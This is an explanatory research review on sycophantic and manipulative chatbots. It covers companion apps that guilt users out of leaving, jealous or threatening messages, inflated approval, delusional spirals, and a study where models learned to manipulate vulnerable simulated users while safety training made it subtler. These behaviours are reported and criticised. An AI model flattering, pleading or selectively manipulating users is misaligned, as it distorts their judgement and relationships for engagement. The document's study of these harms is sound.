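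Curiosity explained why the promise of "one more thing" kept people talking. Anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other replies, as they argued with the chatbot. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The finding on guilt is some evidence against the idea that a needy chatbot keeps people talking by activating their caregiving system, but participants had been using this one for only 15 minutes.

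In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. All of these participants were in paid studies and said goodbye when the researchers told them to. Outside a study, people may be harder to delay if they have a bus to catch, or easier if they have talked to the same companion every night for a year.

### Companions that resist being left

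In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships by interviewing 16 people who had been romantically involved with AI as young adults. Most also shared parts of their chat histories. Six of the relationships were with general assistants such as ChatGPT.

Some companions resisted permanent break-ups as well as ordinary goodbyes. One woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, it told her it had missed her. Another woman's companion threatened to kill itself if she left. A user of the app had created that companion based on a mentally ill character in a book, so the company may not have planned the threat.

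Other features drew people back between conversations. While one participant was visiting her boyfriend, her chatbot companion sent messages asking where she was and why she was "with a person and not me". During conversations, companions also ended many replies with a question, which made it harder to find a natural point to stop.

Chatbot companions seemed more caring when they remembered what users had told them. One woman's companion would suddenly mention a small detail she had shared days or weeks before, and she felt that it had really remembered. But remembering takes a chatbot almost no effort, so it is a much weaker sign of care than it would be from a person.

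Companion chatbots often claimed to be always there. When one participant feared that she would end up alone, her chatbot replied that she would meet many people, "and you have me". It later encouraged her to go out and talk to people, but added that until then she would always have it. General assistants made similar claims. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent 368 emotional messages to four models and found that the replies encouraged companionship much more often than they set limits. OpenAI's o3-mini told a grateful user "I'm here anytime", while Claude encouraged the same user to look after their human relationships too.

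The claim is accurate in the short term but less reliable over time, because the company can change or switch off the chatbot, as users of Replika and GPT-4o discovered.

Participants also valued some of these features. One autistic man had a companion that described family troubles similar to his own, and he thought it was worth the $40 he paid because it helped his mental health. A woman travelling alone felt less lonely when her companion pretended to know a restaurant nearby. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from people who had posted publicly about AI relationships, and participants chose which conversations to share, so these experiences may not be typical.

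### Effect and intent

Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but their evidence concerns what the companions wrote and how people felt about it. The audit shows that apps produce manipulative goodbyes, and the experiments show that these goodbyes make people stay longer. None of this evidence shows that anyone at the companies wanted them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these messages came from training or from developers' instructions, and whether the designers knew how common they were.

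A chatbot's clingy goodbye could have several causes. A company might instruct its chatbot to discourage people from leaving. It might instead reward the model for long conversations, and training might then favour guilt because it keeps people talking, even though the company didn't choose that method. The model might also have learned from romantic fiction how a jealous lover talks, or be playing a character that a user wrote. The audit used popular characters from PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, where users create many of the characters.

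Other features, such as unprompted messages, stored memories and limits on free use, have to be built deliberately, though their purpose may be ordinary. One participant said that arguments with her companion quickly used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make up with it. The company must have chosen to set the limit, perhaps to cover its costs, but it may not have intended the arguments.

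Better evidence of intent would be an instruction telling a character to resist goodbyes, or records showing that a company tested such replies and kept them because people stayed longer. A company that learns what its chatbot does and leaves it unchanged has chosen to keep the behaviour, even if it began by accident. The results for Flourish suggest that companies can avoid such replies.

### What companies gain and lose

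Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, and all three tend to grow when people use an app for longer. At the time of the audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed advertisements, and every app except Flourish sold extras. But a company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra message, so it gains more from a renewed subscription than from another hour of chat.

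Pressure can also drive customers away. In the experiment with the imaginary app, people who read the needy and the forceful replies were much more inclined to quit and to warn others. A simple formula shows how this could cancel the gain:

expected revenue per user = monthly revenue / share of users who quit each month

Suppose a user brings in $10 a month and 5% of users quit each month, so the company can expect $200 in total from each. If needy goodbyes from the chatbot raise monthly revenue to $11 per user but also raise the share who quit to 6%, the company can expect only about $183. A one-week trial might show the extra revenue but miss the loss, much as OpenAI's small trial detected users' immediate approval.

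A subtler tactic might not make customers more likely to quit. The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest, yet those who read it were no more inclined to quit than those who read the neutral reply. If it raised monthly revenue per customer to $11 and left the share who quit at 5%, the company could expect $220 from each customer. The company would then have little reason to drop the tactic to protect its reputation, because customers rarely punish a company for something they don't notice.

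Companies that make general assistants may lose more when users stop trusting them, because people also rely on these assistants for work and facts. OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days. Yang and colleagues also point to lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths and delusions that critics have linked to sycophancy.

It is less clear whether flattery helps companies attract users. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic replies, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed their chatbot less, and thought it less useful, when it was made more sycophantic. Both findings can be true if people like about as much agreement as today's chatbots provide. In that case, competition would give companies little reason to make their chatbots more or less sycophantic.

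## What does sycophantic AI do to judgement and relationships?

The morning after her conversation with the chatbot, Ruth has to decide whether to ring Helen and apologise. Researchers have run several large experiments on situations like hers. In some, sycophantic replies left people surer that they were right and less inclined to make up with the other person, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers compared those replies with.

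### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues published the best-known of these studies in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, approved of what users had done or planned to do. On requests for advice, they compared the models with professional columnists and the most popular Reddit replies.

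| Messages | Number | People approved | Models approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Posts by people whom Reddit users judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | not measured | 47% |

(The 0% is there by design, because the researchers chose only posts whose most popular comment blamed the poster.)

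When asked for advice, the models approved of users' actions 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did (39%). The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps like this one (48, 51 and 47 points), with the last measured from zero because there were no human replies to the harmful statements. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* follows the paper's wording and reports that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm a user's point of view. For the requests for advice, that would mean an approval rate of only about 58% (39% × 1.49).

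The rates also leave out most of the replies:

approval rate = replies that approve / (replies that approve + replies that disapprove)

A reply that answers the question without explicitly judging the user counts on neither side. The appendix to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues gives the numbers needed to put those replies back in. For the requests for advice, they work out like this:

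| Share of all replies | People | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly approve | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly disapprove | 19% | 3% |
| Neither | 68% | 72% |

The models approved about twice as often as people did and, more strikingly, hardly ever disapproved. The 47% approval rate for harmful statements excludes neutral replies. When those are counted, the models approved in about 10% of replies. Excluding them was reasonable, because human annotators could not reliably tell neutral replies from implicit approval. But a reader could easily take the 47% to mean that chatbots endorse nearly half of the harmful things people tell them.

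The most popular reply on Reddit may also be blunter than what most people would tell a friend. Although the comparison shows that chatbots are gentler than Reddit and advice columns, they may not be gentler than the friend who told Ruth her message was unfair.

### Feeling right and making up

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in a dilemma from Reddit. In one dilemma, a man told relatives at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage. Reddit users had blamed the poster in each case, while GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had supposedly done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants were told it came from a person or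 an AI.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some had left someone out of a party or told a friend's secret crush about the friend's feelings.

Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the average was after approval than after disapproval:

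| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had opinions about them. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one.

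People nevertheless thought better of the chatbot that approved of them. In the live chats, they rated the quality of its replies 0.46 points higher and were more willing to use it again for similar questions (by 0.61). They also trusted its competence and integrity more (by 0.43 and 0.45).

The label on the reply affected people's opinion of the adviser without clearly affecting their judgement of the conflict. When participants thought a person had written the reply, they rated the adviser's integrity 1.09 points higher and were more willing to return. But the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make up, and approval had much the same effect under either label. Gallegos and colleagues found a similar pattern for political arguments. Ruth could trust the chatbot less than she trusts her friend and still be just as convinced by its reply.

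Approval also had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. But they gave that opinion after reading the reply, so some may have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them. In the live chats, similar shares of people spontaneously described the approving chatbot (7%) and the disapproving one (8%) as fair or unbiased.

One possible reason people were less willing to make up is that the approving chatbot brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than a tenth of its messages. It might never have asked Ruth what the past year had been like for Helen.

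### Compared with what?

The main limit of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. The researchers instructed one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the two groups therefore combines two effects:

difference = (rating after approval − rating without advice) + (rating without advice − rating after disapproval)

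In the live chats, people rated how right they had been at about 5.2 on average after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. We can't tell how much of this difference came from approval raising the ratings and how much from disapproval lowering them, because we don't know how people would have rated themselves without any advice.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. They also checked that their approving chatbot sided with users about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when given the same conversations. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what would happen if an ordinary chatbot became openly critical, but weaker evidence of how an ordinary chatbot affects someone who would otherwise have consulted nobody.

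The disapproving chatbot was as biased as the sycophantic one, but in the opposite direction. The researchers had deliberately asked for conflicts in which either side might have a case, so some of the people it made readier to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers didn't follow up to find out whether anyone apologised.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, since Ruth could feel entirely in the right without thinking worse of Helen. Still, the result suggests that part of the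 effect in the *Science* paper came from the criticism.

In the broadest comparison between using a chatbot and using no AI at all, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make ten decisions each, out of a set of 30 that included investing, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Before each decision, participants indicated which way they were leaning. Those leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after consulting a sycophantic chatbot than people who had not used one. If the chatbot had made people more extreme, they should have ended up further apart. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the opposite of what happened.

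The chatbot in that study favoured the user's side, with a 29-point bias in raising arguments. But it also raised some opposing arguments and useful facts, and participants moved further from their first inclination when it raised more of them. On questions with a correct answer, it made people slightly more accurate (by 0.12 standard deviations). Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version that was about twice as biased. It brought people's views together less than the ordinary version did, but did not clearly push them further apart compared with having no chatbot.

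Sycophantic help seems to do harm when people start from a mistake and rely on the chatbot to correct it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners solved technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. The more sycophantic chatbot left them more attached to their misconceptions, yet they rated both equally helpful, and most noticed no difference.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. People learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule and try to work it out. Many guess "even numbers going up by two", but the rule is only that the numbers increase. Someone who sees only examples that fit the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, becomes surer of it without getting closer to the answer. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that using AI may strengthen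 this kind of confirmation bias.

These results are consistent if the harm depends on whether the chatbot supplies information that the user lacks. A chatbot can inform an investor about risk even while praising her plan. In Ruth's case, the missing information is that Helen pays the care home's bills, and only Ruth can supply it. Quarrels may therefore be among the worst subjects to discuss with a sycophantic chatbot, although no experiment has directly compared them with other decisions.

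### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on opinions rather than conflicts, with 3,285 Americans. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people talked briefly to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, a second with one told to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

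Conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the questioning one made them less extreme and less certain. However, Conlon and Schwardmann report that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes. The experiments show that a strongly sycophantic chatbot can change people's attitudes, but they offer some reassurance about the ordinary chatbots of 2025.

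As naive realism predicts, people also considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the questioning one highly biased, even though both were following instructions to take a side.

The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which usually occur together. Some chatbots supplied facts on one side of the issue, while others validated or disagreed with the user without supplying any facts. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain users' views were, while validation accounted for most of their enjoyment. Removing validation from a chatbot might therefore make it less pleasant to use without making it much less misleading.

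### Three weeks of agreement

Most of this research involves a single conversation, but people who confide in a chatbot often go back. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five main studies with 3,075 Americans and followed some of them for three weeks. Their sycophantic chatbot agreed with users and supported their views. Their neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without taking a side, and a second step removed any remaining validation from its replies. Both ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone.

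In the first study, 228 people said what kind of support they would want for a personal problem. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI (*d* = 0.77 and 0.64), but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed such a problem with one of the two chatbots. The sycophantic one gave them more of the support they had said they wanted from people, including understanding (*d* = 0.54) and reassurance about their strengths (*d* = 0.73). They did not find its advice more informative.

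In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally talk to about their problem, discussed it with a chatbot, and then imagined raising it with that person. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make the person understand (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). Ruth might put off ringing her friend because her chatbot conversation at two in the morning seemed to have dealt with the problem.

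The three-week study randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could be harmful.

| Outcome | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group | *d* |
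|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | 0.37 points smaller | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | no clear difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | no clear difference | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | no clear difference | 0.01 |

These effects are small. A *d* of 0.20 means that a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The 0.19-point gap is what would result if about one person in five had answered one step lower on the scale. Mood did not differ between the groups. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. That is true if the effects last, but three weeks is too short to tell whether they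 would grow, level off or fade.

Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure in the study, so the result needs confirmation. The published result compares two kinds of chatbot and does not establish that sycophantic AI left people less satisfied than they would have been with no AI. The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that the sycophantic chatbot changed people's standard of comparison. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But the researchers did not control how understood people felt, so something else could have influenced both the gap and satisfaction.

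Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people gradually became less enthusiastic about warm chatbots. Agreement may keep its appeal longer than warmth, or people may tire of a chatbot's jokes sooner than they tire of feeling understood.

Outside experiments, some people describe much larger effects on their relationships. Some Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues worried that constant validation makes people feel justified in cutting others off. One who identified as a mental health professional defended it as "an act of validation and healing" for people with severe depression or trauma. Both could be right about different users, since someone leaving an abusive partner may need to hear that she is not to blame, and Ruth may need to hear that she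 is partly at fault.

### Do people come to think too well of themselves?

In the political experiments, Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, but in the long study, Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant increase after three weeks (*d* = 0.06). They did find a slight tendency for people to rate themselves more favourably than specific people in their lives (*d* = 0.11), but it could be due to chance.

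Timing may explain part of the conflict. Rathje's participants were assessed just after their conversations, whereas the long study compared surveys from before and after the three weeks. A compliment can improve someone's opinion of herself for an hour without changing it permanently. Similarly, the relief from loneliness in the companion trials had mostly gone by the next day.

The comparison groups also differed. Ibrahim's neutral chatbot gave people careful attention and several perspectives on a personal problem, which might have made them feel a little better about themselves. A conversation about cats and dogs probably would not, and a chatbot that keeps questioning someone's beliefs might make them feel worse. If so, a sycophantic chatbot would seem to inflate people's self-image more when compared with either of those than with the neutral chatbot.

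The subject of the conversation could also matter. Someone who hears that her view of gun control is correct may conclude that she is well informed, but hearing that it's fine to neglect her sleep gives her less reason to think she is clever.

The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. The estimate of 0.06 has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, so it is compatible with a small increase but makes a large, lasting one unlikely. Measuring self-ratings both immediately and a week later, with the same comparison groups, would show whether timing explains the difference.

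### Do people prefer sycophantic chatbots?

In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots for three rounds each, without knowing which was which, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were more likely than the others to say they chose their chatbot because it understood them best, but no more likely to think its advice was the most useful. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often considered its advice objective.

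Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones.

These preferences are compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people enjoyed an extra-sycophantic chatbot less than an ordinary one, because the alternatives here were criticism and deliberate neutrality. Ordinary chatbots already agree with their users often. In one of Naveed and Fain's tests, the version without special instructions agreed with a user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the version told to be objective and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. The 54.6% figure also comes from very short conversations, and nearly half of the participants chose something else.

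### How a rational person could be led astray

The worst reported effect of sycophancy is delusional spiralling, in which someone becomes highly confident of an outlandish belief over a long series of conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows with a mathematical model that this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from what she hears.

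Their example is vaccine safety, but Ruth's quarrel works as well. Suppose she wonders whether Helen sold the piano out of spite, and that Helen did not. Ruth starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of the conversation then has four steps:

1. Ruth says what she thinks. If she is 70% sure that it was spite, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately collects two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing towards spite.
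3. The chatbot mentions one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever best supports what Ruth has just said.
4. Ruth revises her belief, assuming that the chatbot picked impartially.

Ruth revises the odds of spite using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. She multiplies them by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4) for each fact that suggests spite and divides them by 1.5 for each fact that suggests the opposite. She becomes 99% sure of spite once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it.

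Now suppose that the chatbot is always sycophantic but never lies. If Ruth says it was spite, the chatbot can support her unless both of its facts point the other way, so she hears a fact suggesting spite 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If she says it wasn't, she hears one only when both facts suggest spite, which is 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). With *p* as her current belief in spite:

chance that the next fact suggests spite = 0.64 × *p* + 0.16 × (1 − *p*)

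At the start, when *p* is 0.5, the chance that the next fact suggests spite is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But suppose that by bad luck she hears three more facts for spite than against it. Her belief in spite rises to 77%, and the chance that the next fact suggests spite rises to 53%. From then on, each round is more likely to mislead her than to correct her, and the evidence gets more one-sided as she becomes more convinced. With an impartial chatbot, the chance would have stayed at 40% and she would probably have recovered. If her early luck had been good, the same process would have led her to the truth faster.

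Every fact she heard was true. Her only mistake was to assume that the chatbot had not selected them for her.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user spiralled, meaning they became at least 99% sure of a false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic and could invent facts. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. A sycophantic chatbot restricted to true facts caused fewer spirals than one that could invent them, but still more than an impartial one.

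The researchers then modelled a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. Spirals became much rarer but didn't disappear. The problem was worst with moderately sycophantic chatbots, because the user soon noticed extreme sycophancy and stopped learning anything from the replies. Chatbots that misled by choosing which truths to tell also succeeded more often with this user than those that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

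Probability theory limits how often an informed user can be misled. If she starts undecided and her assumptions about the chatbot are right, she will become 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the kinds of chatbot she considers possible. Among a billion users, that would still be a great many people. This limit also helps reconcile the model with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. They suggest their results arose because people expect sycophancy and allow for it. In their data, AI advice did more to narrow the gap between people leaning in opposite directions if they used AI at least weekly than if they used it less.

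The model shows that spirals are possible without faulty reasoning, but its numbers are plausible assumptions rather than measurements. Its user has no friend to ask and never closes the app. Most importantly, she starts out giving the idea a 50% chance, which suits a question about Helen's motives better than a question about whether the universe is real. Someone who gave an idea a one-in-a-million chance would need 46 more facts for it than against it to become 99% sure, and would hardly ever voice it. To explain how people come to believe something outlandish, the model probably has to be combined with ordinary human failings, such as counting the same argument twice or wanting the idea to be true.

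### What the reported cases can show

Real cases resemble the model in some ways. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both came to suspect their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral for a time, as some informed users do in the simulations.

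Chandra and colleagues report that by early 2026 the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases. Others had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and families had filed five lawsuits over deaths.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examined what chatbots write during such episodes. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. One described a user's idea as the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 3.6% of messages, the chatbot claimed that other people admired the user. The chatbots often rephrased what a user had written, extended it and praised the result. They sometimes dismissed evidence against it.

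The dismissals fit the model, in which the chatbot withholds inconvenient facts from the user. But the model includes no praise, so it doesn't account for the grandeur. A user who is told she is a genius has a reason to believe it and also wants to, so the real process may be more powerful than the simulated one.

None of this evidence shows that sycophancy caused the delusions. A person who is becoming delusional may talk to a chatbot all night because of the delusion, and give it stranger and stranger claims to agree with. Drugs and lack of sleep can cause psychosis without any chatbot. The logs come from people who had already become delusional, and without logs from similar people who didn't, we can't tell whether the chatbots responded differently to the two groups.

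Some cases would also have occurred without chatbots. In 2019, Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated that about 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, a billion chatbot users would include about 270,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. Three hundred reports are far too few to reveal an increase above that number. They also don't show that the problem is rare, because most people affected probably never contact a support group.

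A sudden change to a popular model would be a better test, because it affects people whatever their state of mind. If spirals had become more common after OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and less common after the company withdrew it, sycophancy would be a much more likely cause. But the update lasted only a few days, while Torres's spiral took weeks.

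## When is this exploitation, and what reduces it?

A chatbot can harm people without exploiting them. Under the working definition, exploitation also requires that someone gains from a person's response to a social cue, and that the person doesn't get what the cue led them to expect. The definition is easier to judge after applying it to cases without a chatbot.

### Four cases

Ruth reads a poem aloud at her mother's birthday party, and it goes badly. Her friend tells her it was lovely. The compliment is false, but Ruth mainly infers from it that her friend cares about her feelings, which is true. The friend gains only an easier evening. If the compliment leads Ruth to spend $500 on printing her poems, her friend has let her down but hasn't exploited her, because the friend doesn't profit from the lie.

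Now suppose Ruth pays a therapist who is warm towards her for an hour a week. The fee doesn't make the warmth exploitative, because Ruth gets the skilled attention that the warmth led her to expect, and a good therapist works towards the day when she can stop coming. A therapist who used the same warmth to keep her coming for years after she had recovered would be exploiting her.

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue that proper behaviour depends on the role, for AI systems as for people. For example, if a user says they feel lonely and depressed and a chatbot replies that it can't discuss their personal life, this would be a serious failure in a mental health app but might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. They also point out that the company behind a chatbot shapes its relationship with the user. A person may know what their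 therapist charges but know much less about what a chatbot's maker wants from them.

Ruth's neighbour Walter, a widower, pays $10 a month for a companion chatbot and talks to it most nights. The company gains, but it is harder to tell whether Walter loses. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, compare a user's life with two alternatives, one without the companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion:

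harm = well-being in the alternative − well-being with the companion

Suppose Walter's well-being would be 50 with no chatbot, is 55 with this one, and would be 60 with one that also encouraged him to ring his daughter. Knox and colleagues count it as harm if a product leaves someone worse off than either alternative, so by their standard this chatbot harms Walter even though he is better off than without it. That may be too strict, since almost any product could be better. It is more reasonable when a company knows of the better design and rejects it because it would earn less.

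The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in 1996 that exploitation can leave its victim better off. A tow-truck driver who charges a stranded motorist five times the usual price takes unfair advantage, even though the motorist would rather pay than freeze. By this reasoning, Walter's company would exploit him if it charged far more because he had nobody else to talk to. The working definition excludes such cases because it requires the victim to end up worse off. But it is easier for researchers to measure whether people are worse off than whether a price is fair.

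Whether this is exploitation also depends on what Walter expects. He may only want a soothing conversation, which the chatbot provides. But if he has come to believe that it would notice if he fell on the stairs, he is relying on monitoring that it doesn't provide.

One night Walter says goodnight and the app answers, "Please don't leave, I need you!" The plea suggests that staying would help someone, when there may be nobody to help. In the experiment on goodbyes, a reply like this kept people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral one. Losing 26 seconds once is trivial, but the harm is greater if it happens every night or if guilt stops him from cancelling. This case fits the definition of exploitation best, provided the company gains from the delay. It would not fit if Walter had asked for a character who begs him to stay.

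### What makes influence manipulative

Unlike exploitation, which is about who gains and who loses, manipulation is about how one party influences another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups.

On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers a chatbot that mentions only the facts on Ruth's side, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parents know what is going on. Broadening it to all non-rational influence would include too much, such as dressing up for a date.

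Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. In 1996 Robert Noggle described it as getting someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the standards for them. This happens when someone believes something false, focuses on something less relevant, or feels guilty despite having done nothing wrong. So a chatbot could trick Ruth without lying, by keeping her attention on the piano instead of the care home's bills. But this account doesn't easily cover peer pressure, which needn't involve any false belief.

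The remaining group treats manipulation as pressure that is stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused. The app puts Walter in a similar position.

Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle now argues that both work by causing a mistake, because a person who gives in to pressure acts against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks no strict definition is possible and that influences can be more or less manipulative. The disagreement matters more for praise than for pleas, because the pleas from Walter's app use both trickery and pressure, while a warm compliment may use neither if he deserves it.

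### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Many accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to intend something, such as leading the other person astray. If chatbots have no intentions, on these accounts either they can't manipulate anyone or the manipulator is the company that makes them.

Some philosophers consider this requirement too strict even for people. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want something from another person and to be reckless about how one gets it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend that.

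In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation without requiring intention. On this "indifference view", influence is manipulative if it serves a goal and the method wasn't chosen in order to show people good reasons. A video site that recommends whatever keeps people watching fits this definition, even if nobody there meant to mislead viewers. A chatbot's plea would also fit if training had favoured it because it prolonged conversations.

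The view may classify too much generative AI as manipulative, a risk Klenk acknowledges. If raters rewarded a sound explanation of compound interest only because it was pleasant to read, the explanation might count as manipulation. In practice, raters also reward accuracy, so good reasons have some influence on the result.

AI researchers often separate describing manipulation from assigning blame for it. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) argues that a language agent's behaviour can count as manipulative without intent, because the aim is to notice and reduce such behaviour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses a notion of intent, but stresses that designers remain responsible for safety even when systems become unpredictable.

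This separation makes sense because Walter's guilt is equally misplaced whatever produced the plea, while blame depends on what people at the company knew and whether they acted on it. OpenAI, for example, acted when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update.

### Social reward hacking

In AI safety research, reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't want. In a standard example, a robot rewarded for cleaning up mess learns to knock over vases so it has more to clean. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, apply the idea to relationships. In social reward hacking, an AI system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Unlike exploitation, social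 reward hacking can happen without anyone profiting.

In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed how this exploitation could arise by training language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. Extra safety training helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. Real users may respond differently, but the experiment suggests that tests on typical users could miss the problem.

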